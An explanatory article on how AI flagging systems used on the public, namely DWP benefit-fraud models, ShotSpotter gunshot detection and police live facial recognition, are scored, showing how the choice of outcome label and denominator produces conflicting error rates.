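# Who decides what counts as success for AI used on the public

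## How a flagging system is scored and who has a stake in the score

A flagging system is software that searches a large number of people, places, claims or posts and picks out a few for attention. Police forces use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an officer when a face is similar enough to one on the list. Welfare agencies use statistical models that score benefit claims for the risk of fraud or error and send the riskiest to a caseworker. Online platforms use classifiers that pick out posts likely to break their rules, for removal or review by a moderator.

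The operator, meaning the police force, agency or company that runs the system and acts on its output, mostly chooses for itself how to judge the results. It may count hits, savings or leads. A lead is a flag sent to an investigator as a possible line of enquiry, not as evidence. Affected people, meaning everyone on whom or for whom the operator uses the system, may care more about how often it singles out someone who has done nothing wrong, and what happens to that person next. An operator and its critics can quote correct figures about the same system and still reach opposite verdicts because they calculate different ratios.

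### How a score becomes a flag

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model since May 2022 to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, described the process in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The model learns from past claims and scores each new request for the probability of fraud or error. If the score passes a set threshold, DWP pauses payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who does not know whether the model flagged it. The caseworker pays or refuses, and that decision goes back into the model as data. DWP is now also testing AI to choose Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

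The referral to the caseworker is called a flag. In facial recognition and gunshot detection, the usual word is "alert." Where to set the threshold depends on the cost ratio, which is the number of false accusations the operator considers as bad as one missed case.

An operator also needs an outcome label, which is a recorded event that it treats as proof that a flag was right. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a referral counts as correct if the caseworker then refuses to pay the advance. The department's own staff therefore decide whether a flag was right, and a mistaken refusal would count as a success in the statistics.

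### Four outcomes and six rates

Every person or place that a system checks falls into one of four groups. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, explains them in *Appendix 1* (2025) using a tool that predicts which postcodes burglars will target. A postcode can be flagged and then burgled (a right flag), flagged but not burgled (a wrong flag), burgled without being flagged (a missed case), or correctly left unflagged because no burglary happens there.

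Statisticians call these true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Those terms are easier to misread than the plain names, because a "positive" is usually bad news for the person concerned. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) deliberately reverses them, using "positive" for a decision the person wants, such as a call to a job interview. In that paper, an applicant whom an algorithm wrongly turns down is a false negative, whereas someone wrongly flagged in a fraud check would normally be called a false positive.

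To see how the rates work, suppose a welfare agency has 100,000 claimants and has overpaid 2,000 of them. Its system flags 5,000 claimants, and 1,000 of those flags are correct.

| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 right flags | 4,000 wrong flags | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 missed cases | 94,000 rightly left alone | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

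All the common rates come from these four counts.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (right flags + missed cases) ÷ everyone checked | 2,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2% |
| Hit rate, or precision | right flags ÷ all flags | 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20% |
| Wrong share of flags | wrong flags ÷ all flags | 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 80% |
| Recall | right flags ÷ (right flags + missed cases) | 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50% |
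| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ (wrong flags + rightly left alone) | 4,000 ÷ 98,000 ≈ 4.1% |
| Overall accuracy | (right flags + rightly left alone) ÷ everyone checked | 95,000 ÷ 100,000 = 95% |

Overall accuracy is the least informative of the six. If the agency flagged nobody, it would still be 98% accurate, because it would be right about the 98,000 claimants it had paid correctly and wrong about only 2,000. When the cases a system looks for are rare, accuracy depends mostly on the people there was no reason to check. The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024), written for public bodies that buy AI, suggests general ranges for good performance of 85% or more for accuracy and 70% or more for precision and for recall, but warns that the right values depend on the use. The invented system meets the range for accuracy but not for precision or recall, and flagging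 nobody would score even higher on accuracy.

Recall is hard to measure in practice. We know about the 1,000 missed cases in the example only because we invented it. A real operator learns the outcomes of the cases it flags but little about the rest, so without further checks it can report a hit rate but not recall. Police forces check by sending officers whose faces are on a test watchlist through the crowd and counting how often the cameras pick them out, a method that the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) prescribes. DWP checks by sending caseworkers a random sample of the advance requests that its model scored as low risk.

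### What the base rate does to the hit rate

A hit rate of 20% sounds poor. But if the agency had picked 5,000 claimants at random, it would have found about 100 overpayments (2% of 5,000), and the system found 1,000. It does ten times better than chance and is still wrong four times out of five, and both facts follow from the low base rate. The dependence is exact:

hit rate = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

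The hit rate depends on how common overpayments are, even if the software's ability to distinguish claimants who have one from those who don't stays the same. With recall at 50% and a false positive rate of 4.1%, the hit rate is about 75% if one claimant in five has an overpayment. If one in 500 does, the hit rate is about 2.4%, so more than 97 of every 100 flags are wrong.

False positives are the biggest problem in searches for very rare offenders. EU law requires member states to screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would still flag 500,000 innocent passengers a year. They add that removing bias would not fix this, because the errors come from the rarity of the offenders.

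A high base rate has the opposite effect and can make a weak selection look respectable. In its Targeted Case Review programme, DWP checks existing Universal Credit claims, which it chooses mainly by simple rules that look for signs of risk. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 923,630 reviews in the financial year 2024–25, of which 187,800 found something incorrect. That is a hit rate of 20%, the same as in the invented case, and roughly 736,000 reviews found nothing wrong. Yet the National Audit Office reports that when DWP checked a random sample of claims for its annual statistics, it found errors in 24%, so the targeted reviews appear to have done slightly worse than chance. DWP answers that the two exercises are hard to compare, since the random check records any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for large ones. That objection is fair, but it also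 means that the published hit rate can't show how good the targeting is.

Reporting only how many times better a system does than random selection can also mislead. DWP describes its advances model as 2.9 times more effective than a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. If 2% of the random sample were fraudulent, about 6% of the requests the model flags would be too; if 20% were, the figure would be 58%. In the assessment, DWP gave the multiple but neither of the percentages.

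### Two rates under one name

In public debate, "false accusation rate" can mean the share of flags that are wrong (80% in the example) or the false positive rate (4.1%). A claimant who has just received a letter from the fraud team would want the first figure, which is the chance that the letter is a mistake. The second is the chance that a claimant with correct payments will get such a letter, which matters to those who have heard nothing.

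The confusion has a long history in policing. In 2019 the press reported, from an independent study of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials, that four out of five people the system picked out were innocent, while the police put the error rate at about 1 in 1,000. StatsChat's *Facial recognition* (2019), a statistician's commentary, traced the gap to two definitions of accuracy. The study divided by the system's 42 matches, only 8 of which were confirmed as correct, while the police divided by all the faces the cameras had seen. A recent annual report from the force, as quoted in a news story in the AI Incident Database, lists 10 false alerts among 3.1 million faces, but the error rate still depends on whether false alerts are divided by matches or by faces seen.

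Some researchers coin new names to distinguish the two measures. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) examines the system that users of the platform X use to attach corrections to posts. It calls the share of published notes that are unhelpful the "pollution rate" and the share of unhelpful notes that are published the "infiltration rate". In the sections below, "wrong share of flags" means wrong flags divided by all flags, and "false positive rate" means wrong flags divided by everyone who should have been left alone.

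### Who has a stake

People want to count different things depending on what they think the problem is. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, observe that residents may see an underlying social problem such as poverty or homelessness where officials see fraud to reduce or costs to cut.

The operator has limited staff. If the agency in the example can carry out only 5,000 reviews, it wants to know how many will find a problem, and it will quote "ten times better than chance". *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that performance matters only among the cases an organisation can act on, and that how many cases to act on is a political decision. Operators also measure savings. DWP's main measure of success for Targeted Case Review is estimated savings, which reached £478 million in 2024–25 against an expected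 £401 million, while the hit rate was 20% against an expected 24%. A programme can succeed by its operator's main measure even as a growing share of the people it checks turn out to have nothing wrong with their claims.

If the operator buys the system from a vendor, the vendor has a product to sell and would quote the 95% accuracy. According to the GovAI Coalition, many vendors rely on technical metrics like this, while public agencies often add their own criteria.

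Overseers such as legislators, auditors and courts tend to ask for figures that the operator has not volunteered. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as age, race and disability. The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It cited a savings target of £14.6 billion but did not give the proportion upheld. Comparing groups is also difficult because measures of fairness can conflict.

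Taxpayers want overpayments recovered at a reasonable cost, and an error rate cannot show whether a model achieves that. The National Audit Office puts the savings from the advances model at £4.4 million over three years and notes that DWP cannot say what the model cost. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the return at no more than about £1.6 million a year.

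The natural figure for wrongly flagged people is the 80%, together with the harm that follows a wrong flag, such as a stop, an arrest, a stopped benefit, a debt or a closed account. Each wrong flag would count as one, though the consequences vary greatly. A legitimate request that DWP's advances model flags takes a median of one day longer to pay. A claimant under Targeted Case Review has two weeks to send in evidence and may lose payments if they miss the deadline.

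Being flagged can also benefit people whose claims are in fact wrong. In many of these cases, the claimant made an honest mistake or the agency made the error. Turn2us (2025), a British charity, points out that overpayments leave people on very low incomes with large bills to repay through no fault of their own. A claimant in that position is better off if the agency finds the error early. DWP's count of incorrect claims also includes people it had underpaid, for whom a flag means more money.

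Victims of what the system is meant to catch would look first at recall. A recall of 50% means that the system misses half the cases, and a burglary victim gains nothing from a low false positive rate if the tool did not flag their street. Higher recall usually brings more wrong flags, and the College of Policing warns forces and vendors not to pursue it too closely because the false alerts could become too many for officers to manage. People whom officers stop by mistake would give the same advice, but because of the stops rather than the workload.

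Affected people therefore want different things, even when they are in the same position. Wernick and colleagues asked 1,550 Finnish adults to weigh detecting criminals against the privacy of innocent travellers, given a number of false alarms among 200 passengers. For air travel, women on average would accept about 29 false alarms and men about 23. Both figures are far above what any police force quotes for its cameras. The risk would fall mostly on people other than the respondents, and the researchers doubt how well people can account for privacy harms to others.

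## What counts as a correct alert: gunshot detection

A gunshot detector's hit rate depends on how people label the outcome of each alert. Whether someone fired a gun is a simple fact, but officers usually arrive minutes after the sound and have to judge from what they find on the street. Published scores for ShotSpotter, which more than 160 US cities have used, range from 8% to 97%, mostly because of differences in how outcomes were labeled.

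### From a loud noise to a police car

SoundThinking, the California company that sells ShotSpotter, places microphones across a neighbourhood to pick up loud, sudden sounds. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, describes how those sounds become alerts. Software locates each sound by comparing the times and angles at which it reached several sensors. An algorithm picks out the sounds that resemble gunfire. An employee at one of the company's review centres then listens to the recording and decides whether it was a gun. If so, the company sends the police an alert with the location and other details. In Chicago, a police analyst passed the alert to the city's emergency dispatchers, who sent officers with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress. The officers looked for victims, witnesses and shell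 casings, and reported an outcome.

The reviewers have little time, because SoundThinking aims for less than 60 seconds between shot and alert. In New York, the average was 43 seconds in June 2023. The news agency AP described a confidential company document listing signs for reviewers to look for, such as an audio pattern like "a sideways Christmas tree". In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims*, a rebuttal to a police reform group, SoundThinking says that reviewers train for two months and must detect gunfire with 99% accuracy to qualify.

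### A contract in which every alert is a success

The New York Police Department (NYPD) had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter by June 2023. When it renewed the contract in 2021, it added a performance standard. The company had to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas, leaving aside silenced and small-calibre guns, and locate it to within 25 metres. The formula appears in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, a review by the city's elected chief financial officer:

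performance rate = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

A missed incident is a confirmed shooting that the sensors did not detect, and a false negative is a shooting that they detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. The formula resembles recall, but its numerator includes every alert the company published, whether or not anyone had fired a gun, while recall's includes only correct alerts. An alert therefore counts as a success as soon as the company sends it, but a shooting counts as a miss only if the police learn of it some other way and tell the company.

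In February 2022 the company published 105 alerts in Manhattan and had 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives. Its performance rate was 105 ÷ (105 + 25 + 5), or 78%. Another 165 alerts would have raised the rate to 270 ÷ 300, the 90% target, even if none of them had been for a real shooting.

Counting only confirmed shootings in both the numerator and the denominator would give a much lower figure. In the best month the auditors sampled, police confirmed 20% of alerts across the city. At that rate, 21 of Manhattan's 105 alerts would have been confirmed, and the system would have caught 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%.

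If the company's performance rate falls below 90% in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, it owes the police a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, but it owes nothing for a wrong alert. In *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), a press release on the audit, the comptroller's office called this a strong incentive to over-report loud noises. The figures fit that explanation. In the first half of 2023, the performance rate rose above 90% in all five boroughs, while police confirmed only 8% to 13% of alerts, compared with 17% to 20% in the two months sampled in 2022. But the figures don't prove it, because the company had also moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, where it had missed many shots, and the sampled months fell in different seasons.

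SoundThinking denies that its contracts ignore false alerts. It says they guarantee 90% accuracy, with the error rate calculated as false positives plus false negatives, divided by all alerts plus false negatives. This formula differs from the one in the New York audit, but using it would have changed the Manhattan example little, because an alert counts as a false positive only if the police report it as one. If officers found nothing at the scene and reported nothing, the alert would still count as correct.

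### What New York police found at the scene

The auditors instead counted an alert as correct if the police had recorded a confirmed shooting, which requires a gun, ballistic evidence, video, an eyewitness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings and classed 47 as unfounded, for example because the noise was firecrackers. For the other 771 they found no evidence either way.

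The hit rate for that month therefore depends on what one does with the 771.

| Outcome label | Alerts counted as correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company published the alert | 940 | 100% |
| Police did not class the alert as unfounded | 893 | 95% |
| Police confirmed a shooting | 122 | 13% |

Officers spent about 427 hours on the 818 alerts they did not confirm, averaging 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert and 20 on each unfounded one. This total assumes one officer per alert and would double if two attended each.

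The NYPD objected that confirmed shootings are the wrong measure. Its records show only what officers concluded at the scene, and evidence that turns up later might confirm more alerts. It also argued that a crime may have occurred even if officers find no evidence of one. It said that officers who respond to an alert deter crime by being there, but admitted that this effect is hard to measure. The auditors answered that the department could track later confirmations but had chosen not to, and that a gap in its own records was no reason to avoid measuring confirmed shootings. When the auditors recommended adopting a better standard, the NYPD replied that it was open to one but that they had not proposed any.

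The police are right that 13% is a minimum rather than an estimate of how often ShotSpotter is correct. But they had no evidence that the true figure was anywhere near 90%, and only they could have collected that evidence.

The label "confirmed shooting" is also weak because it partly depends on 911 calls. A caller can mistake fireworks for gunfire just as a reviewer can, so some confirmed alerts may be wrong. The system may also reduce the number of calls. The Chicago inspector general cites a 2020 study of St Louis in which 911 reports of gunfire fell by about 30% after the sensors were installed. If residents call less because they rely on the microphones, the police will confirm fewer alerts even if the microphones work as well as before.

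The 911 data also show how much ShotSpotter adds to what the police would have known anyway. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 89 had a separate 911 call. The other 33, about one in 28 of all alerts that month, had a ShotSpotter alert but no 911 call.

The NYPD considers speed the main benefit. The auditors found that officers reached the scene 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor shots. That is a gain of 1 minute 38 seconds, compared with the 5 minutes in publicly available data. The police replied that this leaves out the time witnesses take to call. It also leaves out the 43 seconds the company takes to send an alert. Measured from the shot, the gain is 55 seconds plus the unknown time the witness took to call.

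### Chicago's two percentages

The Chicago inspector general looked at 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and found that 4,556 had led to evidence of a gun-related crime. The report's summary gives this as 9.1%, which is the share of all alerts. The body gives 10.9%, which is the share of the 41,830 alerts for which officers had recorded an outcome. The summary mentions the 41,830 outcomes in the same sentence as the 9.1%, which makes 9.1% look like a share of that smaller total.

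The lower percentage is calculated as if police had found nothing at the 8,346 alerts without a recorded outcome. Many of these alerts may be duplicates, since dispatchers marked a similar number of events in the data, about 8,400, as duplicates. In that case, 10.9% is the better estimate. At the other extreme, if officers had found evidence at all 8,346, the share would be 26%.

Chicago's label also differs from New York's because it depends on the crime code that officers assigned. About 1,000 of the 4,556 codes were for unlawful use or possession of a firearm or ammunition, but finding someone with an illegal gun near the scene does not show that the noise was a gunshot. A real shot that left no trace would not count.

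### The company's reply

SoundThinking argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert can be correct even if officers find no evidence at the scene. It considers the alert itself digital evidence of gunfire, with a recording, a time and a location. It says officers may find nothing because they arrived late or had little time to search, because the shooter picked up the casings, because of the type of gun, or because witnesses had left or would not talk. Officers answering 911 calls about gunfire may find nothing for the same reasons. The company adds that the Chicago data come from a period of pandemic and unrest, and that the inspector general examined how the police used the system, not how well it detects shots. It also cites research by the Urban Institute, a think tank, as evidence that police forces with ShotSpotter find shell casings up to three times as often.

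The company also complains that critics ignore the 4,556 alerts that led to evidence. According to its own analysis of the Chicago data, ShotSpotter alerted police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did, and to over 150 more homicides. If even a fraction of those victims got help sooner, the benefit could outweigh many wasted trips. But this claim is about what the system adds, and it doesn't show how many of the other alerts were wrong.

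SoundThinking reports an accuracy of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.5% for ShotSpotter, its gunshot detection system. The second figure appears to be the share of published alerts that were wrong, which the previous section called the wrong share of flags. Both figures come from the company's records, which the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics checked at the company's request. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) describes how an error gets into those records. A police force has to notice a possible mistake and report it, and the company then reviews the incident and decides whether it was a mistake. The company counts every alert that no one reports as correct.

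Edgeworth Economics found that clients had reported 0.36% of alerts from 2019 to 2021 as false, or roughly 2,400 out of 672,496. Its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) found the same rate for 2022. To test whether some clients reported too few errors, the consultants removed the clients that reported least, or assumed that those clients had reported as often as the one at the 5th or 10th percentile. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each case. But this test only compares clients with each other, so it would not reveal underreporting by nearly all of them.

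Police forces have little reason to report more errors. SoundThinking says that they normally notify it of errors rather than confirm alerts, and an officer who finds an empty street has no proof of an error. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) make this criticism and add that the company has not published error rates measured under realistic conditions. On its website, the company answers the question *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* for false alerts by repeating the 0.5% figure.

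The company counts an alert as false only if there was no gunfire, and New York's records allow a rough check of its false-alert rate under that definition. In June 2023, officers classed 47 alerts as unfounded, which was 5% of the total and ten times the company's rate. One month in one city isn't enough to establish the national rate, but it suggests that the company's count leaves out many errors that officers identify.

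The same problem affects the company's claim that 80% to 90% of gunfire goes unreported to 911, which is an argument for buying its alerts. The company cites a study for the Brookings Institution, another think tank, in which only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. The study counted ShotSpotter alerts as gunfire, so if some of them were fireworks, the true share of shootings that people report is higher.

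Researchers call a measurement valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. Neither of the main labels here does, because one records the company's judgement of a sound and the other what officers happened to find. A better test would need gunshots and other loud noises whose source the testers already knew.

### Stops, searches and other people's emergencies

For people who live near the sensors, an alert means that police arrive expecting an armed suspect. The Chicago inspector general linked 1,056 alerts, 2.1% of the total, to reports of stops, in which officers stopped 1,740 people. Officers patted down at least one person in 825 of those cases and recovered a gun in 152. The number of stops is probably higher, because the office could match only reports with the same event number as the alert.

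Frequent alerts in an area also affected stops that were not responses to any particular alert. US police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and courts let them count the character of the area as one factor. The inspector general read a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert. In 10 of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for the stop or their actions during it. One of those 10 stops led to an arrest. In another, officers searched a pedestrian who had made an obscene gesture at them and had something heavy in a pocket. They wrote that they thought it might be a gun, given the many alerts nearby, but they found no weapon.

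An unconfirmed alert that sends officers to an empty street takes up half an hour of police time and also adds to the count that makes the neighbourhood look dangerous. If officers rely on that count, they are treating every alert as a gunshot, as the New York formula does. SoundThinking says there is no evidence that its alerts put officers on edge, and that better information makes encounters safer.

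A correct alert can still end badly. In March 2021, an alert led to the police shooting of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old boy in Chicago. Authorities said another man had fired a gun minutes earlier (Babwin, 2021, *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*). The alert would therefore count as a success under every label above.

Gunshot detection may also slow responses to other 911 calls if officers are busy with alerts. In the St Louis study, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% after the sensors were installed. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School, cites a 2023 Houston Chronicle investigation that found slower police responses in Houston. According to the same brief, Dawson Kinsman and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful effect on response times in Detroit. They also found that 911 calls about gunfire fell by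 42%, then began to rise again the following year.

SoundThinking denies that its alerts slow the response to 911 calls. But it also says that the alerts reveal many more shootings, which increases demand for officers, and that dispatchers put gunfire ahead of less urgent calls. With the same number of officers, people reporting less urgent incidents would then wait longer. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how many of the alerts are for actual gunfire.

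### Contracts since the audits

The New York City comptroller advised the NYPD not to renew its ShotSpotter contract without a fuller evaluation. The department refused, saying there was no time for one before the contract expired in December 2024. In February 2025 the comptroller's office sent the renewal back because of procedural flaws. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that the office could do so only for procedural reasons. Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million.

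Detroit's city council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Chicago had dropped the system, but in November 2026 its voters overwhelmingly backed a referendum on resuming gunshot detection, CBS News reported in *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. Two weeks later, Chicago's council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

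Phoenix uses FireFLY, a rival to ShotSpotter, and on December 2, 2026 its council voted to spend up to $6.1 million on it over five years. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) cites a 2026 review of studies that found no consistent reduction in crime from gunshot detection, though most of the research concerns ShotSpotter. A Phoenix police commander said that crime had fallen in the areas with sensors, but that too many other things had changed to credit FireFLY. The department's own evaluation found that response times in those areas fell from 18 minutes to 12. Unless the police count only confirmed shootings, that average also improves when officers respond quickly to fireworks.

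## What the errors are divided by: live facial recognition

Live facial recognition alerts can be checked more reliably than gunshot detection alerts, because an officer can stop the person the camera picked out and confirm who they are. Police and campaigners mostly agree on how many alerts were false, but they disagree about what to divide that number by, so the error rate for the same deployment can be a few in a million or 100%.

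### From watchlist to stop

Before each deployment, police compile a watchlist of people wanted by the police or the courts and people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) draws up each list no more than 24 hours ahead and deletes it afterwards, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). During the deployment, officers point cameras mounted on a van or lampposts at a stretch of pavement.

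British Transport Police (2026), the force for Britain's railways, says that when the software finds a possible match and raises an alert, an officer compares the camera image with the person and decides whether to speak to them. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of everyone who does not trigger an alert, but the force keeps the ordinary video for 31 days.

*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) is the Metropolitan Police's public log of where it used live facial recognition cameras and what came of each alert. The Met set the alert threshold at a similarity score of 0.64 for every deployment in the log.

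### Ten false alerts, two error rates

The Met's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 counts 3,147,436 faces and 2,077 alerts, 10 of which were false.

| False alerts divided by | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All faces seen | 10 ÷ 3,147,436 | 0.0003%, or 1 in about 315,000 |
| All alerts | 10 ÷ 2,077 | 0.48%, or 1 in about 208 |

The error rate per face scanned matters most to passers-by, and it is almost exactly the false positive rate because hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist. The error rate per alert is the share of alerts that are wrong. Officers need this rate to decide how to approach someone, and anyone judging whether an alert justifies a stop needs it too.

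The Metropolitan Police's press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), gave only the rate per face. The other rate is also low, so the force had little to fear from publishing it. The force added that officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. A short stop can still be unpleasant. The cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson in February 2024, and he later challenged the Met in court. He called the experience "intimidating" and "aggressive", according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025).

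Eight of the ten people were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance was significant depends on another denominator, the number of Black people who walked past. If they made up half the crowd, a system that erred equally often on everyone would still produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about 5.5% of the time, just above the conventional 5% threshold for significance. If they made up 30% of the crowd, it would happen about once in 600 times. The public log has no column for ethnicity, so outsiders cannot do the calculation with real numbers. Even a significant result would not show that the software is worse at recognising Black faces, because the watchlist might contain many Black people, which would give each Black passer-by more potential lookalikes.

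Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police told the civil liberties group it would publish its next annual report around October 2026. In mid-November the Met still listed the 2025 report as its latest. Until the new report is out, the log's entries from January 6 to October 16, 2026 provide provisional figures. They add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. The confirmed false alerts were 0.0004% of faces and 0.59% of alerts, close to the year before.

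The log also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, presumably because nobody established who the person was. If all 50 were wrong, the share of wrong alerts would rise to about 2.3%. Some entries contain mistakes. For Bromley on September 29, the log records seven alerts and four arrests but no true or false alerts. For Uxbridge on October 1, it gives the false alert rate as 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%, a hundred times as much.

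### Two pilots with one false alert each

British Transport Police began a trial at London railway stations in February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group that opposes the technology. The false alert amounted to 0.0003% of faces, the same as the Met's rate, and 100% of alerts. By August the trial had scanned over half a million faces without another alert, and Big Brother Watch (2026) called this a "100% fail rate".

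The Met's pilot in Croydon, south London, ran from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past its cameras, and there was one false alert. Officers made 173 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most one alert in 174 was wrong, or about 0.6%.

The two pilots therefore had nearly the same error rate per face but very different error rates per alert. At the Met's 2024–25 rates, scanning half a million faces would produce between one and two false alerts, so the railway cameras produced no more false alerts than expected. Scanning that many faces would also produce about 330 correct alerts, but the railway police had none.

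One likely reason is the watchlist, which Transport for London says covers only serious and high-harm offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. Another is the threshold. Jaffer's *Londoners wary of Live Facial Recognition rollout* quotes the force as saying it had set "a deliberately high threshold to prioritise accuracy". If that refers to the similarity score, the cameras may have missed wanted people. The article instead takes it to mean the seriousness of the offences, in which case there may have been nobody to find. Neither error rate can show whether the cameras missed wanted people or there were none to find.

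### The case for dividing by alerts

Big Brother Watch (2023) argues that dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned makes the technology look far more accurate than it is, because the result does not depend on whether the cameras find anyone on the watchlist. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the Met's cameras saw 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. The error rate per face was 0.081%, though 87.5% of the alerts were wrong. The group also describes a hypothetical deployment that scans 100,000 people and raises 17 alerts, all false, for which the police could report an error rate of 0.017%. The railway trial three years later had a similar result, with fewer errors.

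The error rate per alert also depends on which deployments are counted. Big Brother Watch's table of Met deployments from 2016 to May 2023 has 177 alerts, of which 150, or 85%, were false. More than half of the alerts came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, where 95 of 96 were false. Without that event, 68% were false. In the deployments from January 2022 onwards, 3 of 19 were false, or 16%, though the group doubts some of the alerts that the police recorded as true. By 2023, the running total was a poor guide to how likely a new alert was to be correct, although it was a fair record of the Met's deployments since 2016.

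The error rate also depends on which matches are counted. In the independent study of the Met's early trials, described in the first section, 81% of all matches were wrong or unverified. Big Brother Watch cites only the 22 matches that led to a stop, of which 14 (64%) were wrong. Officers had discarded some bad matches before approaching anyone, so the 64% reflects their judgment as well as the software's accuracy, while the 81% reflects only the software.

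When the share of the Met's alerts that were wrong fell below 1%, the campaigners changed the main figures they used. In its response to the 2025 report, Big Brother Watch (2025) stressed the number of people scanned and said that most of those flagged were not wanted for arrest. Statewatch concedes that objections based on biased errors are likely to become less convincing as accuracy improves.

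### The case for dividing by faces

The opposing argument applies the base rate effect from the first section to the number of wanted people who walk past. Suppose a million people pass the cameras and the software wrongly flags three of them, which is about the Met's rate in 2024–25.

| Correct alerts per million faces | False alerts per million faces | Wrong share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 657 (the Met, 2024–25) | 3 | 0.5% |
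| 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 0 | 3 | 100% |

Moving the cameras from a high street where many wanted people shop to a station concourse where few pass through can turn an excellent rate into a terrible one, even with the same software. Fraser Sampson, a biometrics expert, made a similar point about the railway trial. Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of a Guardian report, quotes him as saying that the location, time of day, watchlist and likelihood that particular people are present all have to align.

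This is a good reason not to judge software by the share of its alerts that are wrong. It is a weaker defence of a deployment, because the police choose the place, the time and the watchlist. If those choices leave almost nobody to find, the people scanned are subjected to a search that had little chance of success. The railway trial cost about £320,000 and led to no arrests from facial recognition, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The British Transport Police has nonetheless extended the trial to November and into Underground stations, according to its announcement, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

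The rate per face has its own weaknesses. The number of faces is an estimate, and a commuter who passes twice may be counted twice. A single false alert also produces a lower rate at a busy site than at a quiet one. On August 3, 2026, the Met's cameras in Cricklewood scanned 3,500 faces and raised six alerts, one of them false. The log lists the rate as 0.028%, almost ninety times the force's annual figure, because of one error in a small crowd.

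A small crowd can also make a system look more accurate than it is. In November 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tried the cameras on passengers at the port of Holyhead. Its *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists two alerts, both correct, and an incorrect alert rate of zero among about 7,500 faces. By a standard rule of thumb, when *n* trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. Here that is 0.04%, more than a hundred times the Met's rate.

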